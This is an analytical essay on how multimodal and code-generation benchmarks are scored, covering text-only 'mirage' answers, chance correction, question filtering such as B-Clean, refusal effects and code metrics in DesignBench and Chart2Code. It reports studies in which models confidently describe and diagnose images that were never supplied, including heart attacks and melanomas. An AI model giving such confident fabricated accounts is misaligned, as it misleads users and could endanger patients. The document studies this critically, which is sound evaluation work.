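In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical knowledge). The other three were MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For the text-only runs, they deleted the images and changed nothing else, so the prompt still included the instruction to answer from the image.

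Without the image, the four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averaged over the models, the share ranged from about 60% on some benchmarks to 99% on others, and was highest on the medical ones.

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes a picture that nobody supplied and shows no sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them to models without pictures. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate. For a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The explanations look just like those models write when they have a picture, so a tester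 can't tell from the reasoning whether a model used one.

In another experiment from the study, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test on chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's held-out questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had studied 100,000 examples of how the benchmark phrases its questions and answers, which the radiologists presumably had not, so the result doesn't show that it knows more about lungs than they do. It does show that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray.

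The results also depend on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2, which is too lopsided to be chance. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when the prompt implies there is a picture, and reasons more cautiously from the text when told to guess. This explanation is speculative and rests on one model. Whatever the reason, benchmark builders often look for shortcuts by asking a model to guess, and this probably misses some of the questions that models can answer without the picture.

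### How much of the score is guessing?

The Mirage study divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them. The ratio doesn't correct for chance, even though random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

A simple correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and the chance of a lucky guess is c, its accuracy is

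A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c)/(1 − c)

Dividing k without images by k with images cancels 1 − c and leaves

share kept = (A_text − c)/(A_full − c)

Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on four-option questions. The uncorrected ratio is 60/80, or 75%. Correcting both scores for the 25% expected from random guessing gives (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%.

Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to apply this correction to three of their models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated assuming four options per question in MMMU-Pro and five in the other two.

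| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
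| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The average share falls from 63% to 47%. That is still a lot of accuracy without the images, but the correction weakens one of the study's main claims, that in every case the models scored more without images than they gained from having them. After the correction, this is true of only five of the nine rows. Even before it, Gemini 3 Pro was an exception on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them. The claim and these figures may come from different runs.

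Chance matters even more for VQA-RAD, whose 430 questions all have yes-or-no answers. A model that scores 70% with the images would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, keeping 71% of its accuracy. This may partly explain why the medical benchmarks looked the worst.

The correction removes only the points expected from random guessing among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts the 25 points above chance as knowledge. That seems reasonable here, since the model used the text to rule out those options. The formula fails for models that decline to answer, because they can score below chance.

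### Results from the newest models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on SEE, a set of 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The images include spectra, gels and microscope images. SEE's builders had already removed or rewritten questions that could be answered without the images. Withholding the images lowered every model's score, by 14.5 points on average.

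| Model | With images | Text only | Declined because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

The 28 models averaged 35.5% with the images and 14.5 points less without them. They therefore kept 59% of their score without the images, before any correction for chance, which is closer to the Mirage results than the two headline figures suggest.

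Without the images, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 33.8 points and Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 23.5. Astra's drop was larger partly because it declined to answer almost half the text-only questions, which SEE counts as wrong. If it had guessed on those questions and got a fifth of them right, its text-only score would have been about 29.5%, close to Gemini's. A user whose picture failed to upload would much rather the model declined than guessed. Text-only scores are therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which each model declined to answer, which Han and colleagues report.

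Refusals can also distort the score a model gets with images. Claude Opus 5.5 returned 500 empty refusals when it had the images, and Han and colleagues attribute such cases in Claude models to safety filters. It got 55.5% of the other 616 questions right, so the 9.7-point gap between its scores with and without images shows very little about how it uses them.

Text-only results also depend as much on the model as on the questions. On SEE, adding the images raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 23.5 points but Intern-S1 Pro's by less than one. Testing only Intern-S1 Pro would have made the images seem almost useless.

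For ten of the 28 models, the two runs used slightly different versions of the questions, for example with the options formatted differently. These differences probably didn't create the gap, because it averaged 16.8 points in a group of six models for which Han and colleagues confirmed that the questions matched.

### What people lose without the picture

When a model scores almost as well without the pictures, either it ignores them or the questions don't need them. Testing people without the pictures helps to separate these explanations. *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about group behaviour. In some of its 240 situations, every member of a group publicly supports a plan they privately dislike. The model gets the dialogue and one generated picture showing the characters' faces and posture, and has to work out what individuals want or what the group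 will do.

| Average over seven kinds of question | With the picture | Text only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6 | 85.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |

People kept over 95% of their score without the picture, so most questions evidently contained everything they needed in the text. Seeing the picture raised people's scores by only four points. GPT-4o gained about half as much and Qwen3-VL-8B about an eighth as much, which suggests that the models use pictures less well than people do. The paper concludes that current models suffer from severe visual blindness, but a benchmark on which pictures help even people so little is a poor test of that. The paper's list of limitations acknowledges that the text alone is partly enough for some questions.

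### Questions written from the picture

At the other extreme, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, built a benchmark that small models can barely answer without the images. They took 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini wrote three of the questions using both the picture and some text, such as the original question or a series of smaller questions about details. It wrote the fourth from the picture alone. All four sets of questions use the same pictures, so any difference between the sets must come from the questions.

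Six small open-weight models scored between about 1% and 9% without the pictures. Even on the original questions, they scored only 5% to 9%, compared with 40% to 69% with the picture. These scores are far below those in the Mirage study, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Models here evidently have to write out an answer, so blind guesses rarely succeed. Singla and colleagues also tested only small models without the pictures, and larger ones may find more clues in the text. Their claim that the questions can't be answered from text is therefore well supported for small models but untested for the strongest ones.

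Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers in the set written from the picture alone, compared with 12% to 22% in the other three. Gemini apparently could not read pictures well enough to answer its own hardest questions. All eleven models in the main test also scored lowest on this set. Low scores would be expected if the questions require close looking, but any mistakes the reviewers missed would also lower scores.

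Singla and colleagues also tried to improve the model itself by training Qwen3.5-4B on the new questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its accuracy on questions from unfamiliar sources rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. They interpret this as less reliance on text. But all these scores come from runs with the image, so the gain could equally come from better reasoning or better answer formatting. Testing the model without the image before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

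### Filtering out the shortcuts

The usual remedy is to remove questions that models can answer from the text alone. MMMU-Pro removed those that at least three of four text-only models solved, according to a comparison of filters by Lee and colleagues. Yet the models in the Mirage study scored 45% to 50% on MMMU-Pro without images, about 20 to 25 points above chance. Such a filter catches only the shortcuts that the filtering models can find, so it becomes less effective as models improve.

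Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Testers run all the models they want to compare without images, discard every question that any of them answers correctly, and then compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

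Much of this loss is unnecessary. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would discard all of those. With the real models, it discarded 75% of MMMU-Pro. The problem grows with the number of models, and ten random guessers would leave only 6% of the questions.

Stricter rules cause the opposite error, keeping questions that models can often answer from the text alone. If four models answer each question once and a question is removed only when at least three are right, lucky guesses remove just 5% of four-option questions. But a question that each model gets right half the time from the text survives 69% of the time. Collecting more answers per question reduces both errors, which is why MMGist's filter collected 40 per question. It removed 40.7% of the items.

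B-Clean also leaves a set of unusually hard questions. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance for five options. The model had guessed wrong from the text on every surviving question, so it fails again whenever it repeats that guess after seeing the image. Questions with wrong reference answers are also likely to survive, because a model that reasons correctly from the text won't match them. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures of ability.

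They do consider the scores suitable for comparing the models included, and they point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three before and after the cleaning. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and they finished about five questions apart on one benchmark and ten on the other, which could easily be luck.

B-Clean also has an optional step, which Asadi and colleagues left out of their own test. The tester trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the questions already discarded, then removes any remaining questions the model can answer. This uses the same idea as the chest X-ray experiment and can expose patterns that no reviewer would notice. If a benchmark has no training questions, the tester could divide the test questions into five parts, train on four and check the fifth, and repeat until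 every part has been checked. But some patterns are facts about the world, and filtering them out can skew the test. If pneumonia is the most common finding in a hospital's X-rays, a trained model will learn to guess it, and the filter will leave a test mostly about rare diseases.

### Changing the questions instead

Builders can also keep a question and make guessing harder. Going from four options to ten lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%. But the added options have to be plausible, or a model will eliminate them. Each new option might also be a second correct answer.

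Another approach is to print the question inside the picture, so that the model has to read it there. This makes the task more visual but doesn't remove the shortcut, because a model that can read the print can still guess from the same words. It also makes testing for shortcuts more awkward, because the tester has to print the question on a blank background instead of just withholding the picture.

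All these remedies deal with clues in the text, and removing only questions answerable from text can make other shortcuts more common. Suppose a model can answer 50 out of 100 questions from the question text and options, another 20 from the picture and options, and the other 30 only with all three. Removing the first 50 raises the share that can be answered without reading the question from 20% to 40%. On PoVisLE's multiple-choice items, Claude Sonnet 5 lost only about 8 points when the question was missing, which shows that such questions exist. A builder who wants items that require both the picture and the question has to withhold each in turn, as in the four-condition design.

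In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that models answer without the image in two ways. Sometimes the text suggests the answer directly. At other times, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. They argue that cleaning the text would help only with the first.

The researchers looked for evidence in the models' internal activity. They reworded each question four times and compared a model's answers with and without the picture. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer with the picture a mirage, on the assumption that the picture had made no difference. If the model flagged the picture as missing when it was left out, they labelled the answer with the picture genuine. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's internal activity while it had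 the picture. Some classifiers used the difference in activity between two rewordings of the same question. In two open-weight models, these were right 71% to 97% of the time when they used the main stream of activity that runs through a model's layers. The signal was strongest on VQA-RAD, whose short questions offer few clues.

This makes it likely that the models' internal states differ between the two kinds of answer. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds have separate causes, which Ben-Levi and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The labels are also only a proxy for whether a model used the image. A model can use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it, and the method would label that answer a mirage.

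### When the text is part of the job

Text-only success is arguably not always a flaw, because real tasks come with useful text. A radiologist normally knows a patient's age and symptoms before looking at the scan, and considers which diseases are common. A developer repairing a web page has its code. On DesignBench's edit and repair tasks, models did about as well with the code alone as with the code and the picture, and reading the code is a legitimate part of that work. A test without useful text would measure vision more cleanly but resemble real work less.

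Asadi and colleagues reply that a model should refuse to answer and ask for the missing picture, and that people build multimodal benchmarks specifically to measure visual understanding. The second point is convincing for a test that claims to measure vision. A high score on such a test is misleading if the model could have earned most of it from the text, however sensible its reasoning was.

The first reply is less fair to the models in the benchmark runs, because the multiple-choice prompts required them to select exactly one answer, and stronger for the 200 questions without that instruction. It also matters outside benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanomas. If an image fails to upload in a hospital's software, a confident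 diagnosis is far more dangerous than an error message.

The objection also applies only to text cues that would still be useful in a hospital, such as a patient's history, and not to quirks in how a benchmark's builders wrote the wrong options. The text-only model that beat the radiologists may have used both, and we can't tell from its score alone how much it relied on each. Researchers could investigate this by having doctors write new questions about similar patients in their own words. Medical knowledge should still help with those questions, so a drop in the model's score would suggest that it had relied on tricks specific to ReXVQA.

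## What does examining the generated code add?

Two programs can draw the same picture but differ greatly in quality. One may repeat the same block of code for every news item on a page, so a developer has to edit every copy to change the border. Examining the code can also reveal why a picture is wrong, such as whether a tag is missing or the model misread the design.

Xiao and colleagues scored whether the code compiles and whether changes are in the right place and have the right content. They also examined the types of compile errors and the use of reusable components.

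### Whether the code runs

Benchmarks define execution rate differently. To count as running, a page in DesignBench only has to compile, while a program in Chart2Code also has to produce an image.

Checking only whether code runs without errors is least informative for plain HTML, because browsers accept almost any HTML file and there is no compilation step to fail. In FullFront, Sun and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's code for 45 of 200 screenshots produced a blank page. In 88 of 100 tasks that asked for an interactive page, the model produced only an isolated element such as a button. An execution rate that only checks for errors would count all of these as successes.

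The execution rate helps explain the frameworks' appearance scores. DesignBench evidently assigns a CLIP similarity of zero to pages that fail to compile. Qwen2.5-VL 7B averages only 0.09 in React, where 13% of its pages compile, and even unrelated pages usually score far higher than that. Dividing a model's average by its execution rate therefore gives the average for the pages that compiled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 0.60 in Angular, where 69% of its pages compile, so the compiled pages average about 0.88, compared with 0.81 for its plain HTML pages.

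For eight of the nine models, the Angular pages that compile resemble the originals more closely than the plain pages do. The comparison is rough, because the plain pages come from a different source and the Angular pages that compile may be the simpler ones. But it suggests that the low Angular scores come from trouble with Angular's syntax rather than with seeing the design.

Xiao and colleagues also sorted the compile errors by type. In React, the most common were an unexpected symbol, a missing expression and a missing "use client" line, which the React toolkit Next.js requires for components that run in the browser. Vue pages mostly failed because of missing end tags, files that broke off early and faulty attributes. In Angular, the main errors were incomplete blocks and incorrectly imported or exported components. A missing "use client" line lowers the execution rate as much as a file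 that breaks off early, even though a developer can add the line in seconds and the incomplete file may lack half the page.

Xiao and colleagues asked models to fix 30 pages that didn't compile, and the models fixed 53% on average. The individual results are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each model was tested on ten pages per framework. These results are too coarse to rank the models.

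The execution rate is much less useful for edits and repairs, because the model starts with code that already works. A model that returned every page unchanged would score 100%. GPT-4o and the larger Pixtral scored 100% on repairs in all three frameworks, although the AI judge gave those repairs only about 6 to 6.5 out of 10.

### Where the model changed the code, and what it changed

To locate the changes, Xiao and colleagues first turn each program into a syntax tree. A page node might branch into nodes for a header and a main section, and the header into nodes for a title and a button. The tree omits spaces and line breaks, so a model that only re-indents a file changes every line but no nodes. Comparing the trees from before and after an edit gives a list of operations, each of which adds, deletes or modifies a node.

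Let A be the set of operations in the reference answer and B the set in the model's answer. The location score is the number of operations they share divided by the number in either:

location = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the reference answer darkens the background, enlarges the title and adds a button to the header. The model changes the background and the title, but adds the button to the footer and changes a font that nobody mentioned. The reference has three operations and the model has four. They share two, so there are five distinct operations in all, and the location score is 2/5 = 0.4.

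The content score also asks whether the model wrote the right thing in the right place. It adds up the similarity of each matched pair of operations and divides by the same total:

content = (sum of CodeBLEU over the matched pairs) / |A ∪ B|

If the two matched changes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the content score is (0.9 + 0.5)/5 = 0.28.

CodeBLEU extends BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences that Xiao and colleagues also used to check for copying. It normally averages four numbers between 0 and 1: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that weights the programming language's keywords more heavily, the share of matching branches in the syntax trees, and the share of matching data flow, meaning which values the program uses to compute which others. None of these numbers reflects how a page looks. If the reference sets a colour to "navy", "darkblue" and "red" count as equally wrong, although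 few users would notice the difference between navy and dark blue.

Dividing the content score by the location score gives the average similarity of the matched changes, which is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 in the example. Applying this calculation to the 108 React edits helps separate two possible weaknesses.

| React edits | Compiled | Location score | Content score | Content ÷ location | Judge's grade (0–10) |
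|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 7.8 |
| Pixtral 124B | 99% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| Pixtral 12B | 100% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 99% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 92% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 80% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 4.8 |
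| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 1.9 |

When a model changed the same node as the reference, its code was fairly similar to the reference code, with similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.83. Location scores varied far more, from 0.19 to 0.62. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models write code that compiles but struggle to find the part that needs changing.

The last column makes this conclusion less certain. Six models have location scores between 0.52 and 0.62, so nearly half of their operations don't match. Yet their judge scores are about 8 out of 10, which is good on that scale. Those scores should have been lower if the models had missed the right place that often, so many of the unmatched operations are probably harmless, or another way of doing what the user asked.

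The reference answers may also contain changes that nobody requested. The React references come from the V0 service, whose AI may alter other things while it rewrites a page. The Angular references are corrected translations and may contain fewer stray changes. This could explain why eight of the nine models have higher location scores on Angular edits than on React edits, even though Angular is the hardest framework for them to write.

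The formula can also give the same score to a model that misses required changes and one that adds unwanted changes. A model that makes only two of four required changes scores 2/4 = 0.5. A model that makes all four but adds four unwanted ones scores 4/8, which is also 0.5.

### Failure types found by hand

Reading the answers separates such cases. Xiao and colleagues discussed the failures in a random quarter of the results until they agreed on a list of types. For pages built from a picture, the types are compile errors, a disordered layout, missing elements, and elements with the wrong size, position, colour or text. For edits and repairs, they are compile errors, no change at all, a change to the wrong element, a wrong change to the right element, an incomplete change and an unnecessary change.

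Elements of the wrong size were the most common failure in generated pages, followed by missing and misplaced elements. When models failed at editing pages, they mostly made unnecessary, incomplete or wrong changes. In repairs, the most common failures were making no repair, making the wrong one and stopping partway.

Because models often repair nothing, a location score of 0 for that task is ambiguous. If a model returns the code unchanged, B is empty and the score is 0, the same as for a model that changed only the wrong elements. Xiao and colleagues advise developers to tell a model both what the fault is and where it is. The first may matter more for a model that changed nothing, since it may not have detected a fault at all.

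### Whether the model reused components

Components let a developer write a repeated element once and reuse it. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a BBC page with a row of identically structured news items. In Vue, a developer would write one item and use the "v-for" instruction to repeat it for each story. The models instead wrote out every item separately. The page looks the same either way, so image-based measures can't detect the difference.

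On average, the models used components in 0.24% of their React pages, 5% of their Vue pages and 19% of their Angular pages. The smallest percentages are consistent with every model having built all 430 designs in every framework, in which case Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.23% in React would be a single page.

These rates are very low, but nobody has counted how many of the 430 pages a good developer would have divided into components. A short page with no repeated elements may not need any. The prompt may also have contributed to the low rates, because it required the models to reproduce the screenshot exactly, which they can do by repeating code. But it also included instructions to import available components and follow the framework's conventions.

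Frequent use of components doesn't guarantee good code. Qwen2.5-VL 7B used components in 40% of its Angular pages, almost as many as the leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 41%. But only 12% of the Angular pages Qwen built in the main test compiled.

### The eight dimensions of Chart2Code

For charts, Tang and colleagues instead run the reference program and the model's program once each and compare the objects that the plotting library Matplotlib builds in memory. These objects contain every line, bar, label and colour in the chart before Matplotlib renders it as an image. A program that draws ten bars with a loop produces the same objects as one that draws them one by one, so many differences in coding style that would lower a CodeBLEU score do not affect this comparison.

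| Dimension | What the comparison checks | Weight | GPT-5.2's score on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | the colour of each element, matched by its label | 20% | 58.4 |
| Data | the numbers behind the lines, bars and points | 20% | 64.7 |
| Chart type | which kinds of object the chart contains, such as lines or bars | 10% | 94.5 |
| Style | line widths, markers, transparency and similar settings | 10% | 84.7 |
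| Text | the wording of titles and labels, allowing for small differences | 10% | 83.8 |
| Grid | whether each panel shows horizontal and vertical grid lines | 10% | 80.8 |
| Layout | the row and column that each panel occupies | 10% | 61.5 |
| Legend | whether the wording is the same and the legends are in overlapping positions | 10% | 58.2 |

Each score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's items that are right, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model reproduced. If a chart has six legend entries and the model writes four, of which three are right, precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. A model can't raise its score by adding many extra items, because that lowers its precision.

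The separate scores are more useful than their average because they show that GPT-5.2 nearly always draws the right type of chart but does much worse on colours, data, layout and legends. A few of the checks are cruder than a reader would expect from their names. The grid check, for example, ignores whether the lines are dashed or solid, although Tang and colleagues treat the wrong line style as an error when they discuss individual charts.

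The eight dimensions average 70.9 for GPT-5.2 on edits. This is the object score. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini read both programs without running them and grade the same eight dimensions, which gave GPT-5.2 a code-reading score of 75.7. But its chart score, GPT-5-mini's grade for the finished picture, was only 33.0. (The paper's abstract credits GPT-5.2 with 72.21 and 33.41, which are Gemini 3 Pro's results in the tables.)

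### Is the gap in the models or in the scales?

Tang and colleagues interpret the gap of about 40 points as a weakness of the models, which they say write mostly correct code but fail to draw faithful charts. They are certainly right in part, because some faults appear only in the finished picture. For example, a legend can cover the title, or labels can overlap, even if the code sets the right title, legend and labels.

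However, the scores also follow different rules. The object score adds up partial credit for eight dimensions, while for the chart score the judge starts at 100 and deducts points for every difference it sees. Three charts that Claude Sonnet 4 copied show the effect.

| Chart | Object score | Code-reading score | Chart score | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels of grouped bars | 77.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | slightly wrong values, small differences in style |
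| Radar chart | 45.8 | 38.5 | 18.0 | values plotted on the wrong scale, legend moved |
| Eight panels of different kinds | 46.0 | 39.5 | 0.0 | random numbers instead of the data, wrong arrangement |

All the scores are high for the good copy, but the chart score falls much faster as the faults get worse. The eight-panel chart automatically got a chart score of zero because it had several major errors. Its object score was still 46, mostly for text, chart types, legends and some of the data.

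Object scores also stay well above zero for bad charts. When models copied charts directly, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision got an object score of 31.3 and a chart score of 2.6, while GPT-5.2 got 79.9 and 43.7 on the same tasks. The gap between the two scores is about 29 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 36 for GPT-5.2. Because the gap is nearly as large for a model whose charts are almost worthless, it can't be mainly a sign of good code and poor drawing.

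Tang and colleagues report in their main text that both code-level measures correlate poorly with visual similarity, but in an appendix they report a strong positive correlation. The appendix is right about the ranking of models. Across the 29 tested configurations, object scores and chart scores on direct copying have a Spearman correlation of about 0.94. The scores could still disagree often on individual charts.

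The charts still contain plenty of real errors. The people who graded a sample of them were even stricter than the AI judge, and GPT-5.2 scored 58 for colour and 65 for data on measures that don't use the judge. But the results don't mean that 71% of the code is right and only 33% of the picture is.

### The danger of scoring only programs that run

On the task where models received new data as text, Molmo-7B had the highest object score, 70.3, compared with 69.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. But only one of Molmo's 36 programs ran (2.78%), while all of Gemini's did.

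Molmo's score of 70.3 confirms that Chart2Code's averages cover only the programs that ran, which the paper's appendix implies but doesn't state. If failed programs counted as zero, one perfect program and 35 failures would average only 2.8. Tang and colleagues call the result an outlier and attribute it to the very low execution rate.

If failed programs count as zero, the average score over all tasks equals the execution rate multiplied by the average score of the programs that ran. The table shows this calculation for level 3, the tasks with long tables.

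| Level 3 | Execution rate | Chart score: programs that ran | all tasks | Object score: programs that ran | all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 36.0 | 10.8 | 74.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 16.6 | 7.7 | 61.1 | 28.5 |
| Seed-1.6-VL | 26.5% | 25.8 | 6.8 | 68.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.1% | 16.3 | 3.3 | 62.0 | 12.5 |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 10.9% | 22.9 | 2.5 | 67.6 | 7.3 |

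Gemini 3 Pro has the best chart score whether the scoring counts only programs that run or all tasks, but the order below it changes. When all tasks count, Claude Sonnet 4 rises from fourth to second and Seed-1.5-VL falls from third to last. The order changes even more for object scores, where Claude Sonnet 4 rises from last among the five models to first.

Leaving out failures can also reverse a conclusion about what helps a model. Tang and colleagues report that reasoning before answering improved the charts of MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small open model. On the task of copying a chart directly, reasoning raised its grid score from 61.7 to 74.5 and its chart score from 21.4 to 30.0, counting only the charts that ran. But its execution rate fell from 43.1% to 21.1%, and with failures included, its chart score fell from 9.2 to 6.4. The charts that still ran may have been the easier ones, in which case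 reasoning might not have improved any of them.

The same effect can hide progress. Suppose a model completes 10 of 100 tasks with an average score of 60. A new version repeats those results and also completes 40 harder tasks, with an average of 30. The average over running programs falls from 60 to 36, although the new version does at least as well on every task. The average over all tasks, counting failures as zero, rises from 6 to 18.

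Scoring failed programs as zero can also be misleading, because a program with one missing bracket may be almost perfect, and a developer would fix it or ask the model to try again. Most failures at level 3 come from overlong inputs, which also have little to do with how well a model draws charts. It is probably best to publish the execution rate and both averages. To compare the drawing ability of two models, a tester could also use only the tasks on which both models' programs ran, so that neither gets an easier set.

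### When a valid answer differs from the reference

The main objection to most of these measures is that they reward similarity to one reference answer, but programmers can solve the same problem in many ways. For example, if a portrait covers a name, a developer can move the portrait or add space around the name. If the reference adds space, a model that moves the portrait gets a location score of 0, even if both pages look fine.

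Comparing objects instead of code reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Matplotlib, a programmer can place two charts side by side using a grid of one row and two columns, or a grid of two rows and two columns with each chart stretched over both rows. The pictures are the same, but Chart2Code's layout check requires the number of rows and columns to match exactly, so the layout score is 0 if the generated code uses one grid and the reference code uses the other.

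FullFront's Code Score shows how large the effect might be. It compares the order of the tags in two HTML pages and then the text, images and forms, including their styles. Averaged over the four coding tasks, GPT-5 scored only 0.24 out of 1 for text. But people who compared its pages with the originals gave them 8.3 to 8.8 out of 10, depending on the task. They would hardly have rated the pages so highly if three quarters of the text had been missing or wrong, so much of the low score must come from differences that a visitor wouldn't notice, such as how the code divides the text into elements.

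Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the Code Score still penalizes different code that produces the same page. They defend it partly with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the Code Score and human grades. That figure is consistent with a comparison of ten models whose squared differences in rank add up to 14. It shows that the score puts models in roughly the right order, which it could do even if it deducted too much from all of them or was wrong about a particular page.

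A penalty that affects some models more than others would be worse. GPT-4o wrote the first version of FullFront's reference pages and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved it, so a model that writes in a similar style could gain an advantage. Sun and colleagues built a second set of pages with Grok-4 and found consistent rankings, but they concede that they can't fully rule out the problem.

The reference page may not even be the best answer. In another of their tests, five experts compared models' pages with the real pages they were based on, without knowing which was which. The experts often preferred the leading models' pages, both for their looks and for how well they conveyed information. A metric that rewards similarity to the real page would count these improvements as mistakes.

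One alternative is to test what the program does. FronTalk's test cases, the 871 user actions in the benchmark of complex interactive pages, and the hidden checks in Webdev-Bench, all from 2026, accept any code that behaves correctly. A search box passes if it finds things, however the model built it. But somebody has to write the tests, and a careless test can still reject working code, for instance by looking for a button labelled "Search" when the model called it "Find". Behavioural tests also miss anything that doesn't affect behaviour, so the repetitive BBC page would pass them all.

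Builders could also collect several reference answers and score a model against the closest one. The model in the earlier example would get full marks if one reference moved the portrait and another added space. The extra work may be manageable, since two more independent fixes for each of the 111 faulty pages would take about 50 hours at the pace of DesignBench's students. Three answers might cover most of the sensible options for a small repair, but they would cover very few of the ways a developer can build a whole page.

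The third option is to ask whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would accept the change. A reviewer asking this could approve either way of uncovering the name and still reject a page that repeats the same code for every news item. This method is the closest to how developers judge one another's work, but it is also the slowest, and maintainers disagree about what is acceptable. It would be awkward to apply to DesignBench, because each of its pages stands alone, without a surrounding project. Many reasons for rejecting a change, such as breaking the project's conventions or duplicating an existing component, can only arise in a larger body of code.

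## How far can automatic graders be trusted?

A maintainer would take too long to review every answer, so most of the scores behind difficulty tiers and context ablations come from automatic graders. Benchmarks usually use similarity measures such as CLIP and SSIM to compare pictures. For questions with short answers, a program finds the answer in the model's text and compares it with the reference. AI judges make decisions that fixed rules can't, such as whether an edit did what the user asked.

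### CLIP and SSIM

If a and b are the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for two pictures, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

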